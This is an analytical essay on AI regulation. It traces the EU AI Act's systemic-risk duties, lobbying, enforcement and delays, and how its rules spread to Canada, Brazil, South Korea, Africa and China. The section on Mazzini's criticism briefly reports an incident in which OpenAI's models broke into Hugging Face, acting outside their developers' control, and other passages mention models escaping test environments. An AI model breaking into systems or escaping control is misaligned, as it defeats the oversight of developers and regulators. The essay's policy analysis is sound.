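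Discrimination and privacy loss are not among the four. Developers still have to consider other possible systemic risks, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside them. But the order of attention is almost the reverse of that in the national strategies. A recital in the Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, which is close to the scenario the expert group cut from its ethics guidelines in 2019.

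The Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, saw the general-purpose rules as a shift from reacting to technology towards anticipating it, but questioned how enforceable and democratically legitimate they would be. The doubt about legitimacy is understandable because elected lawmakers had left experts to decide what the most important duties would mean in practice.

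### Who lobbied for what

The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, was lobbying on general-purpose AI in 2022. In a brief that May, it called for an outside assessment of every general-purpose system before sale and for developers to consider foreseeable misuse. Although the institute was concerned with extreme risks, the brief mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. The institute warned about biased output, leaks of personal data and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that had told a person to commit suicide. It also argued that European start-ups would bear the costs if the developers of general-purpose systems, mostly American and Chinese, were exempt.

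The institute may have chosen arguments that officials would accept, or it may have kept to problems for which it had evidence. Either way, it presented a proposal that could also reduce catastrophic risks as a measure for rights and small businesses. France published its draft the same month, but the timing does not show that the brief persuaded it. According to the brief, the French presidency was already reviewing comments from member states, and its draft did not go as far as the institute wanted.

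Industry opposed high-risk duties for general-purpose AI. In September 2022 the software association BSA and other trade groups argued in a joint statement that such duties would abandon the Act's focus on risky uses. OpenAI told European officials in a white paper that year that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could put its capabilities to high-risk uses. Microsoft made a similar case to the Commission in March 2023. In late May, shortly before Parliament adopted its position, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would leave the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat.

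In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, tried to measure the imbalance. It used meetings that members of Parliament had reported, which the website Parltrack collected on 12 October 2023. It counted a meeting as being about AI if its title or related file mentioned AI in any language, and sorted the lobbyists into groups such as industry, civil society and academia.

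By one count, there were 277 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 185, or two-thirds, were with companies and trade associations, up from 56 percent from 2019 to 2022. Civil society groups had about one meeting in ten. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when Parliament was considering duties for general-purpose AI. Industry's share was even higher at the top of the Commission, where 84 of 97 meetings on AI were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

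These figures show who had access to lawmakers, but not what they discussed or whether it changed anyone's mind. They omit unreported meetings and, more importantly, lobbying of national governments, which mattered most in November 2023. The Future of Life Institute is also in the same broad category as rights groups that distrusted its agenda. Corporate Europe Observatory itself thought talk of existential risk helped large companies gain political access and distract from present harms.

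Companies got only part of what they asked for in the Act. They avoided having ChatGPT and similar systems classed as high-risk by default. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts, and the final Act allows developers to do their own evaluations. But negotiators kept the stricter tier for the most capable models, which Google had wanted them to reject. Google, Microsoft and Meta also opposed the disclosure of copyrighted training material, but developers must now publish a summary of what they used.

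Companies also disagreed with one another. In October 2023, Microsoft told member states that the law should cover only the most capable models. A few days later, Google argued against the tier for those models. Corporate Europe Observatory's conclusion that large companies had "largely succeeded" now looks too strong. The group wrote before the December agreement, when it seemed possible that the rules would collapse. Lobbying clearly narrowed the set of models with heavy duties, but it does not explain why the remaining duties address loss of control and weapons. No company is known to have requested duties on those risks, and the first drafts did not mention them.

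### Mazzini's criticism of the rushed chapter

Gabriele Mazzini left the Commission after the Act passed and became one of its best-known critics. In a September 2025 interview with the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, he said that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and that the public debate had fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios". Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports his view that lawmakers should have started a separate process, but instead attached new rules to a nearly finished law without adapting the older risk categories to the new technology. With elections due in 2024, he argued, everyone wanted to show that they had acted. In an earlier interview with the Taiwanese magazine *Global Views Monthly*, excerpted by TVBS News, Mazzini said that the chapter on general-purpose models would never have existed without ChatGPT.

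ChatGPT and the open letters put real pressure on lawmakers. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction in her annual speech to Parliament in September 2023, and negotiators agreed on the idea of systemic risk in the last weeks of that year. But the Slovenian and French drafts show that lawmakers would probably have adopted some rules for general-purpose AI anyway. The pressure seems to have changed the kind of rules they adopted. Without it, developers might have had to provide documentation and cooperate with customers, with no separate tier for dangerous capabilities.

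Silicon Continent, which is also critical of the Act, replied that the rush could not explain the Act's other faults, because the high-risk categories and the complicated system of national authorities were already planned before ChatGPT. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Erixon agreed with Mazzini's points but found them unremarkable, having heard them since discussions of the law began. He would cancel the Act and write a better one. Mazzini told the Swiss newspaper that he now doubted whether AI technology should be regulated at all and that closing specific gaps in existing law would have been better.

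Mazzini also urged the EU not to get entangled in "unproven risks", in the Taiwanese magazine's paraphrase. That objection was stronger before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was an example of models acting outside their developers' control, though not a catastrophe. One can accept this and still agree with Mazzini that the chapter is badly written.

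### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The AI Office can now demand information, examine a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Models already on sale in August 2025 have two years from then to comply (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025), but developers replace their best models so often that this delay exempts few of the most capable ones.

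Enforcement began cautiously. The Commission described technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and expected to continue them much as before. Mätzler, who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office was likely to take up safety and security first.

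The AI Office has few people to enforce the Act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff, and McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, counted 38 officials. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. After the Hugging Face incident, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. A duty to report serious incidents is of limited use if regulators learn of them only when the public does.

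### The digital omnibus and the delay for high-risk systems

While these powers were taking effect, the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this change. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties would have applied.

| Rules | Date in the 2024 law | Date after the omnibus |
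|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that produces child abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
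| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The official reason was that companies could not yet comply. European standards bodies were supposed to write technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but missed that deadline and a second one in August. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, reports that only one standard had appeared by then. Many governments were also late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be its point of contact, according to a parliamentary briefing that Gao cites.

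Lawmakers also wrote openly about costs and competitiveness, and some of their changes match industry requests. DIGITALEUROPE got the delay it had requested in March and the lighter treatment of machinery, but the treatment of medical devices did not change. The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component and relaxed the duty to train staff in the use of AI.

The delay may have effects after it ends, because a hiring system that is on the market before December 2027 need not meet the new duties until its provider significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

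Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the omnibus was mostly cosmetic. She considers the high-risk rules excessive and thinks lawmakers delayed them without fixing them. Rights advocates could also object to the delay, because people lose protection in the meantime.

### Whether catastrophic-risk duties now come first

The EU AI Act's main duties on developers of frontier models began 28 months before its main duties on developers of hiring software are due to begin. In December 2026, a company with a frontier model must assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or could itself escape human control, and the Commission can fine the company for failing to do so. A company that sells hiring software does not yet have to show under the Act that it used suitable training data.

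The order was only partly a reversal of priorities. Under the 2024 timetable, the general-purpose rules were already due to start a year before most of the high-risk ones, and the omnibus lengthened the gap. The high-risk rules also need more preparation, because they cover many more companies and require detailed standards and working authorities in 27 countries. For general-purpose models, one office supervises a small number of developers, who can follow an existing code. As a result, the general-purpose chapter, which Mazzini considered rushed, was ready on time, but the high-risk rules his team had planned from the beginning were not.

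The AI Act's rights-based bans on social scoring and certain uses of facial recognition have applied since February 2025. In 2026, lawmakers added a ban on sexual images made without consent, which have identifiable victims. That ban moved quickly through the same legislation that postponed other duties, including protection for job applicants. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply to AI, so a rejected applicant can bring a claim under them, but without the tests and records that the AI Act was meant to provide.

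## How AI rules were copied abroad: Canada, Brazil, South Korea and African strategies

After the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, other governments could use it as a starting point for their own laws. Canada and Brazil had bills with a similar structure within about two years, South Korea passed a law in December 2024, and Kenya and Nigeria are considering bills. Governments that copied the proposal's categories may also have copied its omission of any duties aimed at loss of control or catastrophic misuse. But countries with discrimination laws like Europe's could have arrived at similar rules independently.

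### Four mechanisms of policy diffusion

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choices affect another's. Political scientists usually distinguish four mechanisms: learning, competition, imitation and coercion.

A government learns from others when it studies a policy's results elsewhere and adopts the policy because it seems to have worked. It competes when it matches another country's rules to avoid losing trade or investment. For example, a country whose software firms sell to Europe might adopt European rules so that those firms can follow one set of rules. Imitation means adopting a policy because a large or respected government has it, with little evidence about results. Coercion is outside pressure to adopt a policy, including conditions attached to loans and trade agreements.

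The early copies of the AI Act came before any of its rules applied, so governments could learn little from its results. Officials could study the drafts and the arguments about them, but imitation and competition probably influenced those copies more than learning did.

### The Brussels effect and the predictions of 2022

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU standards beyond the EU. In its de facto form, companies apply European rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. In its de jure form, other governments pass similar laws. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates four effects that people often confuse under this name. One is the direct reach of EU law over foreign companies, which requires no copying.

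European lawmakers cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the AI Act quickly, according to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact but a limited Brussels effect*.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, made the most detailed predictions. They expected companies to sell EU-compliant products abroad if five conditions held: a large European market, strict rules, capable regulators, customers who would keep buying at a higher price, and a high cost of maintaining separate versions. On this basis, they thought this particularly likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

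They also described four ways European rules might enter foreign law. Other governments might consider the rules good, the EU might promote them in international bodies, adoption might be cheaper because companies already complied, or the EU might attach conditions to trade. They predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread by both routes, and that European influence would exceed American or Chinese influence. They urged EU policymakers to write rules that could adapt to much more capable AI, since any mistakes might spread worldwide.

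The prediction about foreign laws has only partly come true. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from the EU and 19 countries without a frontier developer, up to 30 July 2026. It found that governments outside the EU had adopted the EU's high-risk category but not, by name, its category of general-purpose AI models. Among these jurisdictions, only the EU and South Korea had binding duties for model developers to assess risks across the whole economy.

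*Burying the Brussels Effect AI Act Inspires Few Copycats*, from the American think tank CEPA, is more dismissive of the AI Act's influence abroad. It names Peru as the country whose laws echo the European model, and only Canada and Brazil as drafting similar frameworks.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, proposes instead that governments face the same uncertainty, watch one another and copy selectively. On this account, the EU is one influence among several and may also borrow from others. Crum based this on the nature of AI and the content of the EU AI Act, because it was too early to measure the Act's effects abroad. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* also gives reasons to expect the Act's influence to be limited.

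Protection against catastrophic misuse could spread through companies even where legislators copied only the rules on hiring and credit. Schwab and colleagues report one argument against this, that companies can sell one model everywhere and provide the European paperwork only in Europe. The opposing argument is that the EU's Code of Practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would be expensive. If this opposing argument is right, a developer that trained its model to refuse help with weapons would probably sell the same model in Brazil.

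### Telling copying from coincidence

If two countries' laws address the same AI risk, that is only weak evidence that one copied the other. Many countries already prohibit discrimination in hiring, so drafters in two of them could both list hiring software without having read each other's work. Knowing which law came first helps only a little in identifying copying, because all the drafters faced the same new problem when ChatGPT was released.

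Shared wording is better evidence of copying, especially if it is unusual. Editors of old manuscripts similarly infer that two copies with the same mistake probably have a common ancestor. Copying is also more likely if the drafters acknowledge a foreign model, revise their text after the model changes, or include rules that don't suit their own institutions.

Two AI laws can match because both drew on a third text, often the OECD's AI principles, rather than because one copied the other.

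### The OECD principles as a common source

Canada, South Korea and the other OECD members adopted the organisation's non-binding AI principles in May 2019, as did Brazil and five other non-members. The first principle concerns inclusive growth and well-being. The other four concern human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and security, and accountability.

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The European Commission's 2021 proposal contains the same phrase, and so does a Brazilian bill of February 2020, in Portuguese. Because the bill came fourteen months before the proposal, Brazil cannot have copied the EU on this point. Both evidently used the OECD's definition.

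In November 2023 the OECD changed its definition of an AI system to one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The final AI Act, the later Brazilian bill and the South Korean law all use similar terms. The EU therefore copied its definition of AI just as Brazil and South Korea did, as one would expect from Crum's account.

The OECD principles are less useful for explaining which risks the laws leave out. Even the 2019 version covered foreseeable misuse, and a 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways. This comes close to addressing loss of control. Legislators who used the OECD's definition could also have used this passage, and the human oversight provisions in some of their laws partly match it. But a definition only determines which systems a law covers, so drafters still have to decide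 which dangers the law should address.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, as the third part of a bill mainly about privacy. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact systems", a counterpart to the EU's high-risk systems. The government left the criteria for such systems to later regulations.

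The bill covered two kinds of risk, harm and biased output. Harm meant physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. Biased output meant content, decisions, recommendations or predictions that disadvantaged someone, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race, sex or disability.

Both definitions require an affected individual. If someone had used an AI system to shut down a power grid in January, the bill would have covered the disaster as a collection of individual harms, such as residents' frostbite and lost wages. It had no category for damage to an election or a public institution. The main duty also concerned risks from the use of a system, which suits biased hiring software better than a model that escapes its developer's test environment.

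AIDA would also have made it a crime to release a system that went on to cause serious harm, if whoever released it knew or recklessly ignored that such harm was likely. This could have applied to some catastrophic misuse, but only after the harm had occurred.

Existing Canadian law explains some of these choices. The provinces regulate most matters of property and contract, so the federal government had to rely on its powers over trade and crime. It took the grounds of discrimination from an earlier federal statute. European influence is also likely, since the government said it was aligning the bill with the EU proposal, the OECD principles and an American risk-management framework.

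The responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments in October 2023 and provided the full text in late November. The amendments would have listed seven classes of high-impact systems and created separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Developers of general-purpose systems would have had to assess and reduce risks, test their systems and make AI-generated content identifiable. The European Parliament had adopted duties for foundation models that June, and Champagne said one aim of the amendments was to align with the AI Act. ChatGPT had clearly prompted both sets of changes, but given Champagne's stated aim, Canada probably copied at least some of the European approach.

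The parliamentary committee never voted on the amendments. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the end of the parliamentary session, which killed every unfinished bill, including AIDA. The political crisis had little to do with AI, but the next government chose not to revive the bill. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada should stop putting so much emphasis on warnings and regulation.

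Canada has no general AI law. It has a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, a safety institute and a 2026 strategy called "AI for All". The strategy includes a commitment to expand the institute, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code has little influence because the main frontier developers have not signed it. The expert did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to commercialise AI.

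The institute can study risks that AIDA barely addressed, but it cannot order a developer to change a model. Job applicants did not get the protection against biased output that the bill proposed.

### Brazil's two bills

Brazil's first bill, number 21 of 2020, is a short text of aims and principles. Under the version the Chamber of Deputies passed in September 2021, public authorities should make specific rules for AI only when absolutely necessary and leave the details to sector regulators. The Chamber presented AI mainly as something for the state to encourage, although the bill's principles mention rights and non-discrimination.

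Instead of passing that bill, the Senate appointed 18 jurists to write an alternative. In May 2023 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced their draft as bill 2338. It would give people affected by AI the right to get an explanation, contest a decision and have a human involved. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such set of individual rights. The jurists could draw on Brazil's data protection law, which lets people request a review of automated decisions. Crum points out that this law itself followed European data protection rules.

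The bans and the high-risk list are closer to the AI Act, as was the 2023 draft's treatment of general-purpose systems. The draft required providers to assess these systems by their stated purposes, so it repeated the Commission proposal's weakness in handling systems without a specific purpose.

Before passing the bill in December 2024, the Senate added duties for general-purpose and generative systems, including those with "systemic risk". The term is European, but the Brazilian definition refers to significant effects on individual and social fundamental rights, while the AI Act lists rights alongside other concerns such as public health and public security. A Brazilian regulator could still argue that a biological attack violates the right to life, but nothing in the definition would prompt a developer to test for that risk.

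The senators also departed from the European text in places. They banned autonomous weapons systems, which the AI Act leaves to other law. Before the vote, they removed social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list, which suited the largest platforms.

The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies since then. In June 2026 the Chamber's president said progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later Congress postponed the vote until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

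Some of the recent debate still follows the innovation-versus-rights framing. In August, experts and officials asked for a law that protects journalism and copyright without holding back innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026). In June, a committee of the Chamber approved a separate consumer rights bill that provides for human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). Neither report mentions extreme risks in its summary, though two events are a small sample.

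Brazil already has some binding rules from other bodies. The council that oversees its courts requires generative AI incidents in the judiciary to be reported within 72 hours, and the electoral court regulates synthetic campaign material. Schwab and colleagues counted 18 binding provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in Brazil, more than anywhere else in their study except the EU.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

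South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. An earlier draft contained the principle "permit first, regulate later", which human-rights organisations opposed and legislators dropped. The final law still aims both to promote the AI industry and to establish trust in it.

One set of duties depends on how a system is used. A system counts as high-impact if it may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and belongs to a listed area, such as health care, energy, hiring or loan screening. Its operator must manage its risks, be able to explain its results, protect users and provide human supervision. The high-impact category resembles the European high-risk category, though some of the areas differ.

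Another set of rules applies to very capable systems, whatever their use. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Under the government's implementing decree, the rules cover state-of-the-art systems that took at least 10^26 operations to train and whose risks meet a severity test.

The Korean threshold is ten times the European one, so the EU would presume that a model trained with a hundred times as much computing as GPT-3 poses systemic risk, but the model would fall outside the Korean category. Even above the threshold, the Korean duties apply only if a model also meets the other two conditions, whereas a European developer has to rebut the presumption.

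California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses the figure of 10^26, so Korean officials may have taken the number from America and the structure from Europe. But a shared round number is weak evidence of borrowing, and they could also have chosen a high threshold to spare domestic companies.

According to Schwab and colleagues, the Korean law refers to general risks, critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but names no catastrophic risks. An operator might reasonably test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but a regulator would have to infer a duty to do so from the law's general wording. Legislators passed the law in December 2024, seven months before the EU's Code of Practice appeared, so they could not have copied its list of four risks, though the list was available to the officials who finished the decree in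 January 2026.

The law also has no channel for reporting serious incidents to the government, though a draft rule for the most powerful systems was under consultation in July 2026. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised to impose none for at least the first year. Still, South Korea is the only country in the study that wrote its own binding duties for developers, despite having no frontier developer at home.

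### The hiring clause in five texts

A comparison of a single subject, employment, makes the borrowing easier to see. The table paraphrases each text closely and keeps its order.

| Text | AI uses covered in employment |
|---|---|
| European Commission proposal, 2021 | Recruitment, advertising vacancies, screening or filtering applications, evaluating candidates; decisions on promotion and termination, task allocation, monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour |
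| Brazil, bill 21/2020 | No specific clause |
| Brazil, bill 2338/2023 | Recruitment, screening, filtering, evaluating candidates; decisions on promotion and termination, task allocation, monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour |
| Canada, amendments of 2023 | Decisions about employment, including recruitment, referral, hiring, pay, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer and termination |
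| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Judgements or evaluations that seriously affect a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening |

One clause of the second Brazilian bill closely copies the Portuguese version of the Commission's proposal. It lists almost the same items in the same order, and even repeats the European heading about managing workers and access to self-employment. The jurists added other parts of the bill themselves, but this clause is too similar to have plausibly been drafted independently.

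Canada's wording comes from its own discrimination law. The Canadian Human Rights Act of 1977 already listed recruitment, referral, hiring, promotion, training, apprenticeship and transfer, in that order. Canadian officials seem to have borrowed the idea of a list of sensitive uses from abroad and then filled it in from that law.

South Korea's clause is too general to trace to a particular source. Together, the clauses suggest that foreign models and existing domestic law led drafters to address the same risks. Drafters could copy text on hiring from either EU or domestic sources, but in 2022 neither had a clause on AI systems that escape human control.

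### What African governments emphasise

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, studied how African governments present AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements issued by ten countries and the African Union from 2023 to 2026, as well as national strategies and policy frameworks. All the statements were made after the release of ChatGPT, so officials could have responded to the warnings of 2023.

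The researchers rated the emphasis on development as high in every strategy. Nigeria links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that his country's "slumber" worried him more than AI did. European and American officials expressed the same fear of falling behind in 2018.

Ratings for safety, which included ethics and governance, varied much more:

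| Prominence of safety in the strategy | Governments |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Even highly rated governments wrote mostly about disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks. They found little sustained discussion of "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power, weaker democratic accountability and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

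The study has several weaknesses. Its introduction counts strategies from twelve countries, but its method section and table include thirteen. It does not report whether two people coded the documents independently, or how much text a "high" rating required. Thirteen of the fourteen frameworks got the same rating for institutional detail, so that measure hardly distinguishes between them. The ratings also combine all kinds of safety, so the finding about near-term risks rests on the researchers' reading rather than a count.

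Their two categories also leave out much catastrophic misuse. Cybercrime counts as proximate, but engineered pandemics fit neither definition well, so the study cannot show how often governments mentioned them. Schwab and colleagues report that South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, before adopting it. If the country's medium rating refers to that draft, it describes a plan that no longer exists.

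The main finding is nevertheless plausible, because it holds in both kinds of document. Nine countries have safety ratings for both their strategy and their public statements. Safety was less prominent in the statements in four of them (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda), about equally prominent in another four, and more prominent only in South Africa. Officials may include safety in a strategy because foreign readers expect it, then talk about growth in public. The audience and the occasion could also explain the difference.

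### Scarce resources or borrowed templates

The obvious explanation for the African pattern is a lack of resources. A government that has to provide electricity and clinics may sensibly leave frontier AI to others. It also has little power over a model that an American company trained in another country.

Iluobe and Selvan only partly accept this. They object that disinformation, surveillance and job losses already affect Africa, so governments cannot leave safety for later. That is a good reason to address near-term harms, but the strategies already discuss those, so it does not explain why they leave out loss of control. The researchers also suspect that technology companies influence which issues count as priorities, though their study contains no lobbying records.

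A stronger argument against blaming a lack of resources is that European governments, with far more money and staff, also wrote little about loss of control in their first strategies. Poverty may deepen the neglect, but it cannot be the main cause.

Copying from existing frameworks could explain part of the similarity. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act and the OECD principles are gaining momentum, although most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America had no part in writing them. It cites critics who warn that European rules may not suit countries with different social norms and less capacity to enforce them.

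Kenya and Nigeria show why scarce resources and the use of templates are compatible explanations. Schwab and colleagues found that their bills, along with those of Brazil and Chile, contain some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the study. None of these bills has become law. A ministry with few specialists can save work by adapting an existing law, and strict duties are much easier to write than to enforce. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner, and both African bills would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, a profession that barely exists even in richer countries.

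Copying also does not explain why governments adopted some parts of the European model and not others. The final AI Act has contained duties on systemic risk since 2024, so a government that simply copied it would now have them too. Most drafters outside Europe adopted its focus on high-risk uses instead. For Africa, Iluobe and Selvan again explain this by noting that victims of bias and privacy violations are easier to identify than victims of structural risks.

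Egypt may be an exception to the focus on near-term risks. In *Mediatization of National AI Strategies*, Hendawy and Olalere (2026) found that Egypt's first strategy was mainly about growth and competitiveness. But in the strategy for 2025 to 2030, officials discuss accountability, technological sovereignty and unequal digital power. Iluobe and Selvan would class unequal power as a structural risk, yet they rated Egypt's attention to safety as low. The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because Hendawy and Olalere's paper is a conference draft that still has a placeholder for its reason for choosing Egypt.

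## China, where the framing was growth and state control

China is the best available test of whether officials in Europe, Canada and Brazil overlooked loss of control over AI because they were weighing growth against individual rights. Its government gave individual rights less weight, so if that explanation is right, China might have noticed the risk earlier. Its early AI documents paired growth with state security and social order, and leaders who worry about order have an obvious reason to worry about machines that nobody can stop.

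### Jobs, ethics and "controllable" AI in 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Most of the plan concerns research and industry (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The Council wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

Officials also expected AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability. The plan presents this as a benefit of AI, whereas a European civil-liberties group would list such a system among the technology's dangers.

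The Council did name risks: changes in employment, effects on law and social theory, violations of privacy and challenges to international relations. It then promised "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". "Controllable" here referred to the development of the technology and its effects on society, not to whether a machine obeys its operators. A later passage supports this reading, because officials were to keep AI "secure and controllable" by concentrating on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

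The Council came closer when it called for international study of common problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". The drafters did not explain what they meant by alienation. The Chinese word is also the Marxist term for people falling under the power of something they have made, so they may have meant that machines would rebel. They may equally have meant that robots would estrange people from their work or from one another.

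### Superintelligence in the Beijing principles of 2019

In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released 15 principles for developing and using AI. According to Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*, China's leading universities and the technology companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed them. One clause in the academy's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

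Seven weeks earlier, the European Union's expert group had cut most of its passage on the subject, although the original version went little further than the Beijing clause. The difference may be partly procedural, because the Beijing principles had a lead drafter, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while the European text needed the agreement of a large and divided group.

The Beijing drafters also asked developers to respect "privacy, dignity, freedom, independence and rights", according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). Their short document covered both rights and superintelligence, which suggests that concern for the first need not exclude concern about the second. The drafters were worried about growth too. *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), a reprint in a German data-protection journal, adds that governance should not hinder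 the proper use of AI.

"Control" in this text mostly means that developers should control hazards. China Daily paraphrased their duty as trying their best "to control and avoid potential ethical, legal, and social risks".

In June a national expert committee, created by the government that February, issued eight governance principles. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) lists fairness and respect for privacy among the first four. The fifth treated controllability as an engineering quality, alongside transparency, reliability and the ability to trace what a system has done. In the eighth, the committee called for continuing research on the risks of more advanced AI. This was only one sentence, but the document had official standing, and reviewers noticed nothing comparable in most European strategies at the time.

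The key terms in these texts are hard to translate. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives the committee's aim as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" AI, with a slash because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies. "Controllable" has a further meaning in industrial policy. Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay in a Communist Party magazine, calls for an "independent and controllable" path of AI development out of concern about foreign suppliers of chips and software. When Chinese officials promise controllable AI, they may therefore mean stable employment, reliable software or domestic chips, and only sometimes mean a machine that people can switch off.

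### What the binding rules of 2021–2023 covered

The Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator) and other agencies issued three sets of binding AI rules while the European Parliament and Council were still arguing over the AI Act.

| Subject of the rules | In force | Threats to public order | Harms to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Illegal content, manipulated lists of trending topics | Unfair price differences, addictive design for minors, excessive pressure on delivery workers |
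| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Fake news, unlabelled content that could mislead the public | Editing a person's face or voice without consent |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Content that attacks state power, national unity or "core socialist values" | Discrimination, misuse of personal data |

The last column contains more than the phrase "state control" suggests. Chinese users gained a right to turn off personalised recommendations, and platforms had to consider couriers' pay and hours when designing the software that assigns deliveries. But these rules protect people from companies and offer little protection from the state, which European civil-liberties groups usually worry about.

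None of the three sets of rules required a developer to test whether its model could escape human control or help someone make a weapon. The drafters did single out powerful services, but they measured power by political influence. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise society must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. This test covers a chatbot that discusses history with millions of people, but not an unreleased model that can break into a power company's network. The rules on generative AI exempt research and development that produces no service for the Chinese public, a gap they share with the European Commission's 2021 proposal.

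The simplest explanation is that the Cyberspace Administration wrote the rules. Its main job is to police online content, and it extended that job to content that algorithms select or produce.

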